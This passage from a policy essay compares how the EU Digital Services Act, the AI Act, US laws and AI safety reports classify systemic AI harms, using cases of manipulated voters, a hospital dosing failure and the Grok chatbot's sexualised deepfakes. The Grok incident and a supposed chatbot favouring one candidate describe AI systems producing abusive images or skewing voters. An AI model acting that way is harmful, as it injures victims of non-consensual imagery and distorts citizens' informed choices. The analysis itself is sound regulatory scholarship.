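The categories also overlap. Case B belongs under discrimination, but it also fits under fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination, and under the economy, which includes harm to the labour market that worsens inequality. If officials added up the harm in each category, they could count the same 6,000 missed interviews three times and report 18,000. Case A belongs under warfare because that category's description mentions biological weapons, even though the attacker isn't fighting a war. It could also count as a security threat.

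### Voters, deepfakes and hospitals

Cases A and B are easy to classify because one is clearly catastrophic and the other clearly diffuse. Three harder cases test the classifications better.

In an election with ten million voters, the leading candidate is ahead by 150,000 votes. A campaign uses an AI model to write personal messages, and one voter in a hundred switches from the leader to the rival. Those 100,000 switches change the margin by 200,000 votes, so the rival wins by 50,000. The voters who switched may not much regret it, but the country has a different government.

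The DSA covers this well if the messages spread through a large platform, because elections are on its list. If the campaign sends them by email, the DSA's risk duties don't apply. California's catastrophe law doesn't apply because nobody dies and no property is lost, and discrimination law is irrelevant. Unless an election law applies, separate laws leave the email campaign uncovered. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* has two obvious places for the harm, democracy and information.

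The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class the campaign as malicious use. If a popular chatbot instead described one candidate more favourably than the other without anyone planning it, the same 100,000 votes could shift, but the cause would be a malfunction, or perhaps a systemic effect on people's ability to make informed choices. The classification would depend on whether anyone intended the result, which investigators might never find out.

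A real example of the second case occurred in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more. The harm happened quickly, like a catastrophe, but affected thousands of people separately.

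On paper, the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best at handling harms that fit more than one category. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being among the risks at issue. The same harm can fall under all three headings without causing problems when one regulator investigates them together.

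Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. In its latest report, as Scott and Jahangir describe it, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as content made elsewhere. The investigation that began in January is still open.

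Overlap between laws is a more serious problem than overlap between headings. The AI Act covers the model behind Grok, and a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply this week. To avoid duplicate work, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the Act's risk duties if the platform has complied with the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the platform's assessment also covers the model. X's assessment did not, so the presumption could have left nobody assessing the harm.

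The American catastrophe laws wouldn't cover the Grok images, which fall short of their thresholds and aren't among the listed kinds of incident. Congress addressed such images in a separate statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent. The Safety Report puts the images under malicious use, a category that is accurate about the users but describes little of the company's role. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company chose to leave out safeguards.

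For the third case, suppose 200 hospitals use the same model to suggest drug doses. An update makes it misread a unit of measurement, and 60 patients die over one weekend before anyone notices. At least 140 of the hospitals have no deaths from the error, so the pattern is as hard to spot locally as the bias in Case B. But together the deaths are a sudden disaster with a single cause.

Sixty deaths exceed California's threshold of 50, but the state's catastrophe law doesn't apply because a dosing error doesn't involve help with a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. The hospitals and manufacturers would still be subject to medical device and negligence law. The DSA doesn't apply because hospital software isn't a platform. The 2025 Safety Report had two categories that could cover the case, malfunctions and "single points of failure", and it counted the second as systemic.

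The taxonomy is very broad, but none of its 13 categories clearly covers a plain accident. The control category concerns AI that acts against human interests, and the security category concerns national and international threats. None is about public health or the failure of vital services, although Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions both.

| Case | Digital Services Act | Separate American laws | Safety Report | Taxonomy of 13 categories |
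|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (A) | Only if the attacker uses a designated service | Catastrophe law | Malicious use | Warfare, perhaps security |
| Biased hiring (B) | Not covered | Discrimination law | Malfunction in 2025, left out in 2026 | Discrimination, fundamental rights, economy |
| Manipulated voters | Covered on large platforms | Gap without an election law | Depends on intent | Democracy and information |
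| Sexual deepfakes | Covered under several headings | Gap until a separate law | Malicious use | Fundamental rights, perhaps others |
| Hospital failure | Not covered | Outside catastrophe law despite 60 deaths | Malfunction or systemic | No clear category |

The AI Act itself covers these cases fairly well. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, and the Code lists major accidents among the examples companies must consider. The Grok images are harder to cover because older image models can also make them, and under the most likely reading of the Act, a systemic risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models.

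### Separating the definition from the duties

Hacker and colleagues propose removing that condition and defining systemic risk separately from the set of models that carry duties. Their definition would cover significant negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale, whichever model caused them. Another provision could select the models by training compute, test scores, release date or company size.

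They would also drop the requirement that a risk have a significant impact on the EU market. In the meantime, they want guidance to clarify that "market" includes the rights and laws that shape it, so that a company can't dismiss discrimination because its economic effects are hard to trace.

Under the proposal, the risk from a biased screening model below the compute threshold would legally count as systemic, but the model's provider might still have no legal duties. The proposal would immediately stop the provider of a larger model from leaving out hiring bias on the ground that older models are equally biased. Case A would also remain a systemic risk after ordinary models caught up with the best ones.

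For smaller models, a definition without duties would leave the applicants with the same rejections, even though the bias would be officially recognised as a systemic risk. Recognition would still have some use. Legislators would have to justify each exemption openly, and when they next reviewed the threshold they could ask how much recognised harm fell below it.

Companies worry, conversely, that a wider definition would give covered providers an open-ended duty to look for every social harm. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that including risks to fundamental rights makes costs harder to predict. Legislators could reduce the burden by covering fewer companies, as the proposal allows, but each of those companies would still have to look for more harms.

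A further objection is that vague rules on systemic risk could give officials wide discretion without a clear democratic mandate. Palumbo raises this concern in work that Hacker and colleagues discuss. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" at least limit that discretion. Without them, much would depend on how the Commission and the courts interpret "significant" and "at scale".

Vague words can also help companies. The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper in which Theodoros Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity of "high-impact" and "significant impact", for example by arguing that a serious risk isn't systemic. The proposal would remove "high-impact" from the definition but keep the idea of significance, so a provider could still argue that a three-point gap isn't significant.

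The DSA offers some evidence on how this would work, because it already separates the list of risks from the test for which companies have duties. The list applies whatever technology a platform uses, and the duties depend on its number of users. This has let the Commission fine companies for poor assessments without first proving that their technology was advanced. But X's reports suggest that some of the dispute then shifts to which products are covered, since a company can accept that sexual deepfakes are a systemic risk and still leave out the product that makes them.

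Legislators would also have to choose thresholds that suit both kinds of harm. Hacker and colleagues suggest several thresholds without assigning them to particular harms. None is based on the number of users or affected people, which would suit a harm like Case B better than training compute does.
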